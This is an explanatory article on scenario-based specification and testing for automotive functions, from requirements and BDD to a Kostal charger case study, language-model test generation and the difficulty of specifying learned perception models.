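# Scenario-based specification and testing of learned perception in vehicles

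## How are vehicle functions specified and tested?

In scenario-based specification and testing, engineers describe short sequences of events on the road, specify what the vehicle should do in each, and run the same descriptions as tests. Car makers use this method to develop driver assistance and automated driving. Both depend on perception, the software that turns camera, radar or lidar data into statements about the surroundings. Perception today usually runs on neural networks, which are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

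Automatic emergency braking is a simple example of such a function. A pedestrian steps into the lane, the driver does nothing, and the car has to stop by itself.

### Requirements and the V-model

Development starts from requirements. Assessors rate development work at car makers and suppliers using *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), from the German car industry association's quality management centre (VDA QMC). It defines a requirement as a statement about the product that is unambiguous, testable, measurable and necessary for the product's acceptance. "The car should brake for pedestrians" does not meet this definition because it gives no speed or distance, so two testers could disagree about whether a car passes. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) describe the same problem for following distance in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated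 Vehicles*. Keeping a safe distance is a functional requirement, which becomes a technical requirement when someone states the distance in metres.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the whole vehicle must meet this requirement: a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road shall stop before it reaches a pedestrian who appears in its lane 30 m ahead. The car is moving at 13.9 m/s. If the brakes slow it by 8 m/s², the braking distance is v²/2a = 13.9²/16, or about 12 m. The car covers the remaining 18 m in 1.3 seconds, and everything that comes before full braking must happen in that time. Engineers divide the time among the parts. Perception might get 0.6 seconds to report the pedestrian, planning 0.2 seconds to decide on braking, and the brake system 0.4 seconds to build up pressure, which leaves a little over a metre to spare. Dividing a requirement on the whole vehicle into requirements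 on its parts is called decomposition, and it lets a supplier work to one of these figures without knowing the rest of the car.

*Integrated and Iterative Requirements Analysis and Test Specification* (Wiecher, Fischbach and colleagues, 2021) describes current practice in the car industry as top-down. Engineers break high-level requirements into smaller ones that a team can implement, then derive tests from the requirements at each level. The paper's method adds a bottom-up process that starts from the written specifications of existing components.

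The V-model draws this order as the letter V. The left leg runs down from the wishes of customers and regulators to the design of single pieces of code. The right leg runs back up through the tests, and each test checks the product against the text at the same height on the left. With the levels that VDA QMC uses, the braking function could look like this:

| Left leg | Braking example | Test on the right leg |
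|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder requirements | The car avoids hitting pedestrians | Validation: does the product meet expectations in its intended use? |
| System requirements | From 50 km/h, stop for a pedestrian 30 m ahead | System verification |
| System architecture | Camera, computer and brakes share a budget of 1.2 s | System integration verification, including signal flow and timing between parts |
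| Software requirements | Report the pedestrian within 0.6 s; request braking within 0.2 s | Software verification |
| Software architecture | Perception passes a list of objects to planning | Component and integration verification |
| Detailed design | One routine computes the time to collision from metres and metres per second | Unit verification: unit tests, code review, static analysis |

Traceability is a record of which requirements and tests belong together. VDA QMC requires links in both directions, between requirements at neighbouring levels and between requirements and tests. If a manager raises the speed in the system requirement from 50 to 60 km/h, the braking distance grows to about 17 m and the time before full braking shrinks from 1.3 seconds to under 0.8. Engineers can follow the links down to the three time budgets that no longer fit. In the other direction, someone who finds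 a failed unit test can follow the links up to the vehicle requirement it affects. However, VDA QMC warns that linked texts can still be inconsistent with each other.

The V-model pairs each specification with the test that checks it, and teams may go through it many times in one project. Jagan Rajagopalan of Elektrobit, a vehicle software supplier, told S&P Global Mobility that the V-model remains valid but is becoming more modular and iterative.

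Two safety standards apply to the braking function. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), uses the V-model as its reference process and requires makers to control the risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a software crash that loses the brake request. The required measures grow stricter over four levels from A to D. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives guidance on hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification or performance of the function is insufficient. ISO wrote it for functions that rely on complex sensors and processing algorithms, and it covers cases such as a camera and a network that work correctly but miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. This division seems likely to last, because the draft part on production and operation for the third edition of ISO 26262 excludes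 the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems from its scope. ISO closed the comment period on that edition's draft vocabulary in March 2026.

### Behaviour-driven development

In a conventional project, the requirements are kept in a database and the tests in program code, and the two can become inconsistent. Behaviour-driven development (BDD) puts both into one text. It grew in the early 2000s out of test-driven development, in which a programmer first writes a test, watches it fail, and then adds code until it passes. Newcomers to that practice often did not know what to test or what to call their tests, so BDD had them write each test as a sentence about what the software should do, in words that customers also use. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) describes BDD as a process in which the team writes scenarios, which are more abstract than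 test cases, before implementing the behaviour, as in test-driven development.

A BDD scenario has three parts. *Given* sets the starting situation, *When* names the triggering event, and *Then* states the outcome that must follow. Most teams write them in Gherkin, a small set of grammar rules for plain text. For the braking function a Gherkin scenario could read:

```gherkin
Feature: Emergency braking for pedestrians

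  Scenario: Pedestrian in the lane on a dry road
    Given the car drives at 50 km/h on a dry, straight road
    And the driver does not brake
    When a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead in the car's lane
    Then the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian
```

A tool makes this text run. The best known is Cucumber, which works through the lines one by one and looks for a step definition that matches each. A step definition is a piece of code with a text pattern attached. In JavaScript, the one for the third step might be:

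```javascript
When("a pedestrian appears {int} m ahead in the car's lane", function (distance) {
  simulator.placePedestrian({ metresAhead: distance })
})
```

Cucumber matches the line to the pattern, extracts the number 30 and passes it to the function, which here places a pedestrian in a driving simulator. The functions for the Given lines have already set the speed and the road surface. The function for the Then line reads the car's final position and raises an error if the car touched the pedestrian. Cucumber then reports success or failure for each scenario. To cover more cases, the team can write a scenario outline, which has placeholders instead of 50 km/h and 30 m and a table of values underneath. Cucumber runs the same four lines once for each row of the table.

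Dominik and Drechsler point out that an asterisk could replace any of the keywords without changing the implementation. The step definitions contain all the technical meaning, so Cucumber's description of Gherkin as an unambiguous specification is true only of the text together with that code. Two teams could write the same sentence and run quite different tests if one binds "appears" to a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked van and the other binds it to a figure that materialises in the middle of the lane.

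### Two meanings of "scenario"

The Gherkin text above is a usage scenario, an example of what a user or other stakeholder expects. Wiecher and colleagues use "scenario" in this sense. Engineers who test automated vehicles use the word to mean a driving scenario. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) repeats the usual definition, which comes from Ulbrich and colleagues: a development over time through at least two scenes, with the actions and events that occur and the goals of those involved. A scene is a snapshot of the scenery, the movable objects and the state of the actors at one moment.

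Usage scenarios and driving scenarios overlap and are easily confused, but in practice they differ in the *Then*, which gives the expected behaviour. A driving scenario for the pedestrian case gives the road, the car's speed and the moment the pedestrian leaves the kerb, and it can be complete without specifying whether the car should stop. Menzel and colleagues state that it becomes a test case only once someone adds the expected behaviour and the test equipment. They list what ISO 26262 requires in a test case specification: an identifier, a reference to the thing under test, preconditions, environmental conditions, input data with their timing, and the expected behaviour with acceptable variations. The usage scenario supplies the expected behaviour but leaves much of the input data open. It omits the pedestrian's clothing, the position of the sun and the parked cars along the road, all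 of which a camera picks up.

Testers took to driving scenarios because the older way of proving safety, driving many test kilometres, becomes too expensive at higher levels of automation. But people who work with scenarios at different stages need different things from them. Experts who discuss hazards need ordinary language, and a simulator needs numbers. Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed three levels of abstraction. A *functional* scenario describes the participants and their relations in words from an agreed vocabulary. A *logical* scenario turns those words into parameters with ranges, optionally with probability distributions or conditions that tie one parameter to another. A *concrete* scenario fixes one value for every parameter. The pedestrian case, again with illustrative numbers, passes through them as follows:

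| Level | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car drives along a straight town road. A pedestrian steps off the kerb and crosses in front of it. |
| Logical | Car speed 20–60 km/h; pedestrian speed 3–8 km/h; distance between them at the first step 10–60 m; lane width 2.5–3.5 m |
| Concrete | Car speed 50 km/h; pedestrian speed 5 km/h; distance 30 m; lane width 3.0 m |

Only concrete scenarios can run as tests, and their number depends on the number of variables, the width of their ranges and the size of the steps between tested values. *SceML* (2021) explains this with a similar example, in which a bicycle crosses the path of a turning car. In the pedestrian case, steps of 5 km/h for the car, 1 km/h for the pedestrian, 5 m for the distance and half a metre for the lane width yield 1,782 concrete scenarios. Halving every step yields 19,635. Testers reduce the number by grouping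 values that should lead to the same behaviour, testing at the edges of the ranges and choosing combinations systematically. Menzel and colleagues concede that these techniques offer no way to determine how much coverage is enough.

The expected behaviour also changes within a single logical scenario. A car travelling at 60 km/h cannot stop for a pedestrian 10 m away, since braking alone takes 17 m. To handle this, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues sort critical scenarios by outcome in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from PRISSMA, a French project on approving automated vehicles. They want systematic sampling where the system should avoid the accident, and samples picked by experts where it can only make the accident less severe. They see no use in testing where it can do nothing. The *Then* clause "the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian" is therefore right only in the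 region of the parameter space where the system should avoid the accident.

The three levels are also used outside research. Régnier and colleagues find them in the United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving and in documents of the French transport ministry. One car manufacturer specified logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025). The same paper shows that "concrete" can mean either a chosen value for each listed attribute or a full trajectory for every participant. A list of attributes may leave the exact movements open.

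The operational design domain (ODD) sets the outer limits of the ranges. It is the set of operating conditions for which a system or feature is designed, such as weather, time of day, area, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. Régnier and colleagues describe a trial shuttle whose ODD includes intersections and pedestrian crossings but excludes roundabouts, U-turns and merging at low or high speed, because the test track had none. A vehicle can still end up outside its ODD, for example when a shuttle that should not run in heavy rain gets caught in a shower. Régnier and colleagues want the scenario database to include such cases too, to check that the system responds adequately.

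### The modular driving system

In many vehicles the driving software is a chain of modules. Perception uses raw sensor data to identify what is around the car, and localisation determines where the car is. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into commands for steering, engine and brakes. In the braking example, planning compares the distance to the pedestrian with the car's speed and requests full braking, and control passes the request to the brakes.

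A perception model receives sensor data. A camera provides a grid of brightness values, about 6.2 million numbers for one colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Lidar provides a cloud of points in space, and radar provides a set of reflections with distances and relative speeds. The model commonly returns a list of objects, each with a class, a position, a size, a velocity and often a confidence value. For example, an entry might describe a pedestrian 30 m ahead and 0.4 m right of the lane centre, moving left at 1.4 m/s, with a confidence of 0.93. Some models instead assign every pixel to a class such as road, vehicle or person, which is called segmentation. In a strictly modular design, planning works from the object list alone, so if the pedestrian is missing from the list, the car does not brake, even if the other modules work well.

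To judge such a list, testers need the ground truth, a record of what was really there. Régnier and colleagues describe two ways to get it. On real roads, people label the recorded images by hand, or accurate reference sensors measure the scene at the same time. A simulator provides the ground truth directly, because the program that draws a pedestrian already stores that pedestrian's exact position.

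## How were user scenarios and component texts joined in a conventional project?

Wiecher and colleagues tried out their combined method at Kostal, a German company that supplies electronics to car makers. The product was an on-board charger, the unit in a battery electric car that converts alternating current from the grid into direct current for the battery and exchanges signals with the charging station. They chose the charger's plug interlock function, which locks the charging plug in the socket so that nobody can pull it out during charging. The function contains no learned component and falls under level A, the least strict of the four safety levels in ISO 26262.

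### Why the top-down breakdown had failed

Top-down specification works best when one organisation controls the whole product and its requirements rarely change. With charging, other companies develop the charging stations, supply equipment and smartphone apps, each on its own schedule. One charger must also handle 11 kW three-phase supply in Europe, 7.2 kW single-phase supply in China, and several charging standards. When one of these outside systems changes, the charger's requirements may change too, and engineers then have to break them down again.

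Several groups also shared the work inside the charger. One Kostal team wrote the low-level logic that drives the locking motor. A second team, at another site, wrote the software that evaluates the signals from the charging infrastructure. An external company supplied the application logic, which takes in the evaluated signals and requests the lock. Kostal received only an interface specification for this component. It had no requirements or component tests for the application logic and did not know its detailed behaviour, although the integration test of the interlock had to include the component's signals.

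Kostal's process called for sequence diagrams, which show the messages components send each other and the order in which they send them. Test designers based integration tests on these diagrams. The company's experts reported that drawing and updating them by hand was not feasible for large applications because requirements and component behaviour changed too often. As a result, the diagrams often no longer matched the software. Wiecher and colleagues document this problem first-hand, but they rely on earlier studies for the wider claim that top-down specification does not suit connected vehicles. They did not run the same project with and without top-down specification to compare the results.

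### From a user's sentence to a chain of messages

The work began on the user's side. *Scenarios in the loop* (2020) had already combined BDD with an executable modelling language, and the Kostal study took this over as its top-down half. The researchers, with three experts involved, wrote a Gherkin feature for the interlock. Slightly reworded, it reads:

```gherkin
Feature: Plug interlock

  Scenario: Driver plugs in at socket A
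    Given the driver has put plug A into socket A
    When the socket passes its pilot signals to the charger
    Then the charger recognises plug A and locks it
```

The pilot signals are electrical signals on the charging cable that show whether a plug is present and the state of the charging process. Cucumber used the feature to generate a test skeleton, which is program code with an empty block for each Given, When and Then. The researchers filled these blocks by hand with events, which here are messages between parts of the system. In the When block, the charging socket sends the pilot signals. In the Then block, the test waits for the message that makes the locking motor move.

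The filled skeleton covers only what enters and leaves the charger. To describe what happens in between, the researchers used the Scenario Modeling Language for Kotlin (SMLK), a framework built on the general-purpose programming language Kotlin. An SMLK program consists of many short scenarios, each capturing one aspect of the behaviour and running as its own thread. A scenario can request an event, wait for one or forbid one. At each step the program picks an event that some scenario requests and no scenario forbids, and every scenario waiting for that event moves on. An engineer can therefore add a requirement as a new scenario without changing the existing ones.

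Scenarios that describe messages between components are called inter-component scenarios. In simplified form, with some invented names, the one for the pilot signal looks like this:

```kotlin
scenario(chargingSocket sends hardwareControl.cpSignalHW) {
  requestParamValuesMightVary(
    hardwareControl sends controlPilot.cpSignalSW(anyStatus, anyValue))
  requestParamValuesMightVary(
    controlPilot sends application.plugState(anyState))
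}
```

The first line is the trigger. When the socket sends the raw signal, the hardware control forwards it to the control pilot component, which evaluates it and passes the result to the application logic. The long command name means that the values in brackets are placeholders, which a more detailed scenario may later replace, so engineers can run the whole chain before anyone has settled the details.

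*BeSoS*, Wiecher and Greenyer's 2021 paper on the tool behind this step, shows the replacement with a different example. A service offers a driver nearby charging stations with their prices. The scenario for the overall system uses two made-up stations, with prices of 295 and 289, so that it can run. A second scenario, for the advertising service alone, asks each station for its current price and builds the offer from the answers. When both run together, the detailed scenario forces the program to collect the prices before it sends the offer, and the collected prices overwrite the made-up ones.

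The Kostal project developed its scenarios one test at a time, using a procedure called test-driven scenario specification, which applies test-driven development to requirements. An engineer writes or generates a test for one requirement, adds or changes scenarios until the test passes, and then reruns all earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. This rerun can reveal requirements that contradict each other.

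The supplied application logic needed different treatment because no text described its behaviour. The interface specification listed only each signal's name, data type and intended use. The researchers used this and the Gherkin feature to work out which messages the component had to receive and send for the plug to lock, and then wrote the missing behaviour into the test. After the user has connected the plug and the socket has sent its signals, the test waits until the application has received the evaluated pilot signals, sends a locking request on the application's behalf, and waits for the command to the motor. The model therefore contains Kostal's assumptions about the component. A run can pass even if the real application would hold back its request, for example because it first checks something missing from the interface specification.

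Once the chain was complete, the researchers stepped through it in a simulator, which drew a sequence diagram from the run. When the requirements change, a new run is enough to update the diagram, as long as someone keeps the scenarios current.

### From component text to test cases

For the bottom-up half, the researchers worked from the written specification of the control pilot component, with six experts involved. Of its 255 requirements, 89 define interface names and their use, 27 define variables, and 4 concern the component's configuration. The other 135 are functional, meaning that they state expected behaviour. Of these, 79 are written as cause and effect, and 56 are static, such as an instruction to set a signal to its initial value without specifying when.

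A tool called Specmate generated tests from the 79 cause-effect sentences. It first uses dependency parsing to arrange the words of each sentence in a tree according to their grammatical links. It then compares parts of the tree with 38 stored patterns and extracts the parts that contain a cause or an effect. From these it draws a graph whose nodes are the causes and effects, with links that carry the logical operators *and*, *or* and *not*. Finally, it derives the test cases by working back from the effects to the causes.

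Suppose the text contained this made-up sentence: "If the signal status is OK and the signal value is 3.0, the component shall report a connected plug." The graph has two causes joined by *and*, and one effect. It yields three tests:

| Signal status | Signal value | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| OK | 3.0 | reports a connected plug |
| not OK | 3.0 | does not report it |
| OK | not 3.0 | does not report it |

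The rules leave out the fourth combination, in which both causes are false. Testing it would reveal little, because the component would stay silent even if its software ignored one of the two conditions. For *n* causes joined by *and*, the method needs *n* + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, so five causes need 6 tests instead of 32.

The second and third rows depend on how one reads "if". Read literally, the sentence leaves open what the component does when the status is not OK. In *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2022) cite their earlier study, in which practitioners disagreed about whether "if" in a requirement also means "only if". Their newer tool, CiRA, lets the user choose and generates the negative tests only under the "only if" reading.

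The researchers compared Specmate's tests with the 204 that Kostal's test designers had already written by hand for the 79 requirements. Specmate produced 167 tests from 68 of the requirements, and 145 of these matched a manual test, covering 71% of the manual set. The test designers judged the 22 new tests correct and worth adding. Thirteen belonged to five requirements for which nobody had written any test. The other nine were negative tests, which check that something does *not* happen under the wrong conditions. Designers seem to overlook these because they think first of the case in which everything works.

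Specmate missed 59 manual tests, 32 of them because of language problems. Eight sentences had missing or misplaced commas, which led to incorrect parse trees, and the parser did not recognize some of the complicated variable names. The other 27 tests belonged to nine requirements that lacked necessary information, which the test designers had filled in from their own knowledge of charging.

CiRA was meant to cure the language problems. It labels each piece of a sentence with a trained language model instead of relying on a grammatical tree, and Fischbach and colleagues ran it on the same Kostal requirements:

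| | Specmate | CiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements processed, of 79 | 68 | 72 |
| Tests generated | 167 | 194 |
| Manual tests reproduced, of 204 | 145 (71%) | 139 (68%) |
| New tests | 22 | 31 |
| New tests judged relevant | 22 | 23 |

The newer tool found more of the cause-effect sentences but reproduced slightly fewer of the manual tests. Of the 65 tests it missed, 16 came from the seven requirements it had failed to recognise, and the designers considered another nine superfluous. For 37 of the remaining 40 relevant tests, the requirement did not contain the necessary information. At Kostal, then, the quality of the text soon limited what better language processing could achieve. The results for an insurer and a telecommunications company were similar. Across all three firms, CiRA reproduced 71.8% of 578 manual tests and missed the rest mainly because requirements were incomplete.

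### The joint run

Modelling all 79 requirements would have been a lot of work for one function. The message chain from the top-down half showed which ones mattered for locking the plug, and this reduced the number to 12, with 35 generated tests. Driven by these tests, the researchers wrote component scenarios, which describe how a single component reacts to incoming events. The one for the control pilot comes down to a condition:

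```kotlin
scenario(hardwareControl sends controlPilot.cpSignalSW) {
  if (status == RTE_E_OK && value == 3.0)
    request(controlPilot sends application.plugState(CONNECTED))
}
```

The researchers then reran the Gherkin feature with the inter-component and component scenarios together, and the test failed. It had passed before because the top-down model specified only the order of the messages and left the signal values open. The component text, however, required the status RTE_E_OK, a standard code in car software for a successful operation, and a signal value of exactly 3.0. The researchers stepped through the run in the simulator, found where the two descriptions did not match, and fixed the feature test by adding the exact signal value to the test scenario.

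The repaired test connects a user's expectation with a number from a component specification that no user would mention. The researchers changed the test and kept the component text because they assumed the text was right. If a car maker had asked for a wider tolerance around 3.0, the same failure would have meant that a sentence in the component specification needed revising. Wiecher and colleagues see this as a separate use of the method, because it indicates early whether a supplier can reuse an existing component after the top-level requirements have changed.

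The joint run used only models of requirements, not the charger's program code or motor. It showed that the two sets of documents agreed with each other, which is valuable before anyone has built the product. The generated tests can also serve as input for testing the real code.

Wiecher and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited. They evaluated the method in a single project, which they chose because they had access to it, and on a small set of requirements, so they cannot say how it scales. They applied the method to only one function and Specmate to only one component text. The first two authors matched the manual tests to the generated ones themselves, though the company's experts checked the result.

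### The follow-up on timer charging

In *Model-based Analysis and Specification of Functional Requirements and Tests*, Wiecher, Mandel and colleagues (2023) then applied the approach to a larger function, timer charging, which lets a driver set the charge level the battery should reach by a certain departure time. They started from 67 stakeholder requirements that a car maker had given to Kostal. The same generation technique produced 111 tests from the 57 requirements that were functional. Under one requirement, the charger's software must pass on the data once the driver has activated timer charging and set both the charge level and the departure time. This requirement yielded four tests, one with all three conditions met and three with one condition missing in each.

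The main addition was a central model that links every requirement to the tests derived from it, the question those tests should answer, and the equipment on which they run. The equipment matters because some tests can only run on certain test benches. Two departments at Kostal tested timer charging on different benches, and one test had to read back the time stored in a hardware timer. Only the software integration bench had the necessary debugging interface.

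The researchers evaluated the method by gathering opinions from two senior managers, who discussed an example the researchers had worked through themselves, and 11 master's students, who used the method for a week in three small projects. Both groups responded favourably. The managers thought the method took too much effort for small projects but was worthwhile for large ones with several test benches. The researchers did not measure whether the method saves time or finds more faults, and the question of scale remained open.

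### What language models added

Specmate needed 38 hand-made patterns and had trouble with commas. Large language models can read untidy text and also write code, and by 2025 several groups were using them for most of the steps that the Kostal researchers had done by hand. *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs* (2025) describes fully automating the tests for a web server inside a vehicle. The team kept the existing sequence of steps, using a language model for each step that had been manual and conventional software for the rest.

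*Req2Road* (Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Kostal method. The group, which includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz, started from 36 written requirements for a system that detects a child left alone in a parked car. If the driver does not respond to a warning, the system escalates from the horn and lights to air conditioning and finally a call to the emergency services. Language models wrote Gherkin scenarios from the requirements and a flow chart, linked the phrases in them to vehicle signals, and generated the step definitions. The Gherkin scenarios ran without changes for 32 of the 36 requirements. Most problems came from vague special cases and from sentences with "or" that did not list all the options.

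The accuracy of the link to the signals depended heavily on the number of candidates. The group used the Vehicle Signal Specification, an open catalogue of standard names for vehicle data. Given a shortlist of 16 signals, GPT-4o-mini found all four correct ones and added no wrong ones. With the full catalogue of 982 signals, it found two of the four and added four wrong ones. The pipeline therefore first runs a search to narrow the catalogue.

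Zyberaj and colleagues ran the generated tests for the air conditioning step in simulation and then in a real car, where the system raised the cabin temperature from 18 to 22 °C. They note that they measured only whether the tests run, not whether they find faults. They name wrong expected values as a key risk, because a model may infer a threshold or a time limit incorrectly from the text. In the simulated run, the test's Given line sets the signal "child detected" to true, so the test does not check whether the sensors and their software would recognise a child.

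*Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (Ayman, Sedik and colleagues, 2026) addresses scale, which the Kostal study could not. Car projects can have thousands of requirements, too many for a language model to process at once, and a model that processes them one at a time misses the connections between them. The paper's method first sorts requirements into groups with similar meaning. The model then writes tests for each requirement, with the rest of its group as context, and further tests for the group as a whole. In a set of requirements for automated parking, one requirement limits the display's response time to 200 milliseconds and another requires several languages. The group test checks that the limit holds in every language, which neither requirement would suggest by itself.

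An automatic checker looked for invented content in these tests, such as numbers or operating states without a basis in the requirements, and found none in 89.59% of them. In one of the seven data sets, the added context cut the share of tests the checker flagged from 51% to 16%, while in others it made hardly any difference. Ayman and colleagues left review by human experts to future work.

Free text remains the main source of such errors. In a case study on engine control, Shrestha (2026) found that language models had a high success rate when they generated tests from requirements in a structured notation with fixed grammar rules. When they worked directly from natural language, they invented content and got details wrong. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a review of 26 studies, lists invented content, weak traceability and the lack of standard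 benchmarks among the open problems.

Models can also write the requirements themselves. Balu, Geissler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, tried this for the perception system of Apollo, an open platform for automated driving. GPT-3.5 received the name of a component and a known weakness, such as camera-based detection getting worse in rain, and wrote a safety requirement. The test set had 58 such tasks, with reference answers from safety experts. Giving the model access to safety standards and Apollo documents hardly changed how similar its answers were to the references. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers, and no human expert reviewed them.

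The reference answer for the rain example is that worse camera performance shall not lead to an incorrect estimate of the state of other vehicles or obstacles. This is a sensible safety goal, but it is of little use as a component text in the Kostal sense because it does not specify how large an error counts as incorrect or how much rain the camera has to cope with. A test generator would have to invent a pass mark.

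Today's models are stronger than those in these studies, so error rates are probably lower now. A strong model may fill some gaps from general knowledge, as the test designers at Kostal did. But in the finished test, a plausible guess at a missing threshold looks the same as a documented one, so someone who knows the component still has to tell them apart.

### What the method takes from a component

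The joined method uses three things from a component: cause-and-effect sentences, a finite vocabulary of signals, and exact expected values. The sentences supply the conditions to vary, so Specmate had no use for the 56 static requirements. The vocabulary lets engineers link a phrase such as "the socket passes its pilot signals" to a message that a program can send and a test can observe. The exact values determine whether a test has passed, and they revealed the mismatch in the joint run. Kostal had only the vocabulary for the supplied application logic, so the researchers had to write the cause, the effect and the expected response themselves.

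## Why can a perception model's behaviour not be written out in text?

To apply the Kostal method to the pedestrian detector in the braking example, engineers would need a component text. Its main sentence might be "If a pedestrian is in the car's lane, the model shall report a pedestrian." Specmate could split this into a cause and an effect and derive a positive and a negative test, but neither test could run as written. A test program can directly set the status and value that the control pilot component reacts to, but the detector reacts to an image, and the sentence does not specify which images show a pedestrian in the lane.

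| Needed from the component | Control pilot at Kostal | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-effect sentences | Causes are signals | Causes are facts about the street |
| Finite vocabulary of signals | Two named inputs | A named list of objects as output, but 6.2 million unnamed numbers as input |
| Exact expected values | "Connected" | Class and position within some tolerance; no correct value for the confidence |

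The detector has a finite number of possible input images, but if each of the 6.2 million numbers in an image can take 256 values, that total has about 15 million digits. Engineers can refer to groups of these images only with everyday words such as "pedestrian at dusk". Once someone has set a tolerance, a tester can compare the detector's reported distance with a measured one, but there is no measurement on the road to compare with a confidence of 0.93.

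The words in the sentence have no definition in pixels, nobody has a complete rule for recognising people, the model's performance is measured in rates, and retraining can change what the model does. These are separate problems, and not all of them prevent engineers from describing the model's behaviour in text.

### Interface and mapping

An interface specification describes the form of a component's inputs and outputs, but not the mapping, which is the rule that assigns an output to each input. Engineers can specify the interface of a perception model as precisely as any other. For example, the model outputs a new list of objects every 50 milliseconds, and each object has a class from a fixed set, a position in metres from the front axle and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers can test all of this without knowing what was in front of the camera. About a third of the control pilot's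 requirements concerned only interfaces, so a good part of a conventional component's written specification has an equivalent for a learned model.

The mapping has no such equivalent. Engineers could have the test send "pedestrian, 30 m ahead" in place of the detector, just as Wiecher and colleagues had their test stand in for the supplied application logic. The rest of the chain would then run, but the test would cover only planning and braking. Someone at Kostal's supplier could presumably have written down when the application logic requests the lock, but even the team that trained the detector could not write the corresponding rule for it.

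The interface text is also less complete than it looks, because it can list "pedestrian" as a permitted class without specifying whether that includes a construction worker standing in the road.

### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined the software process requirements of ISO 26262 one by one and asked whether they suit components trained on labelled examples. The standard assumes that a component's safety requirements are complete, so that engineers can verify each refinement against the level above it. To find out how far one can get with a pedestrian, Salay and Czarnecki wrote a condition in formal logic. Shortened, it reads:

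Ped(I) ≡ there are l₁, l₂, t, a₁, a₂, h in image I such that Leg(l₁) ∧ Leg(l₂) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a₁) ∧ Arm(a₂) ∧ Head(h) ∧ all parts are connected

The formula is exact, but nobody can apply it to an image without a definition of "leg", which is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Dark trousers in front of a dark hedge may differ from their surroundings by only a few brightness levels. Salay and Czarnecki call this difficulty the grounding problem, after a related problem in cognitive science. The formula defines "pedestrian" using four other concepts, and nobody can fully specify those either. A vision-language model, which relates text to images, can pick out legs and heads, but it also learned them from examples, so using it to check the formula would replace one unspecified component with another.

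Salay and Czarnecki's way out is a specification language closer to the images. A wire-frame figure with movable joints captures what people mean by a standing person, and a program can try to fit it to the pixels. Deformable Part Models, an older technique for detecting pedestrians, work in this way, although they still learn part of their content from examples. Salay and Czarnecki therefore accept unconventional forms of specification, provided that these meet four demands:

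- **Abstraction:** it stands for a large, possibly infinite, set of cases.
- **Formal semantics:** it has an exact definition of which cases belong to the set.
- **Interpretability:** a person who examines it can grasp the limits of the set.
- **Automated reasoning:** a program can query it and draw inferences from it.

The English sentence about the pedestrian in the lane is abstract enough but has no formal semantics. The trained network is, in a sense, a complete and exact description of its own behaviour, because its weights determine an output for every possible image, but no one can find the limits of "pedestrian" by reading millions of weights.

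Grounding is a problem for rules that should cover all images. A person can label a single image by looking at it. A simulator places the pedestrian itself, so grounding is no longer a problem for the test's input. The written rule can then run as a test, but only on images that the simulator draws.

### The missing rule

Salay and Czarnecki also propose that, before development begins, engineers check whether they can completely specify a safety requirement and meet it with an ordinary program. If so, they should write the program instead of training a model. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". The first needs a learned component because nobody can list the necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian. For the second, they consider lidar or radar with conventional signal processing sufficient. This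 seems optimistic, since a drifting plastic bag also reflects lidar pulses and someone would have to decide whether it counts as an obstacle. But the example shows that a stricter requirement can sometimes avoid a term that is hard to define, such as "pedestrian". A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian. It needs to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles only in cases such as an unavoidable collision with one of two obstacles.

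A team that follows this advice trains models only for tasks without a complete rule, so it cannot write out a model's behaviour in full. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) also describes the lack of design specifications as unavoidable, because networks perform well by learning parameters that engineers cannot specify by hand. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) adds that testers therefore seldom know the correct outcomes in advance.

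The argument does not cover every case, because some teams may train a network for speed or convenience even though a rule exists. They can then check the network against the rule. A missing rule also affects only part of the V-model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a forerunner of Salay and Czarnecki's report, points out that engineers can require a component to identify pedestrians and trace this requirement to the relevant hazards. In the braking example, the requirement to report the pedestrian within 0.6 seconds stays in place, but the levels below it, which would break "pedestrian" down into conditions on pixels, remain empty.

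### Rates and retraining

Jakobsson and Rohacova (2024) interviewed ten people from a car maker, two of its suppliers and a research institute for *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems*, and found that companies in the field write requirements on learned models as percentages. If the text requires the model to find 99% of pedestrians, a model that achieves exactly this rate has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one person in a random sample of 100. A model that finds only 90% passes a test with one pedestrian nine times out of ten. To be 95% confident of the required rate, a tester needs about 300 independent cases without a miss. By contrast, one failed run at Kostal was enough to prove that two documents did not match.

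A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same image, so the randomness in its errors comes from which images it receives. Engineers can write an error rate into a requirement, as they have long done for hardware failures. However, a rate does not specify which pedestrians the model misses, and two models that each detect 99% of pedestrians can miss different people. If the missed 1% all wear dark coats at dusk, the braking function has a dangerous gap, even though the model has the same average as one with scattered errors.

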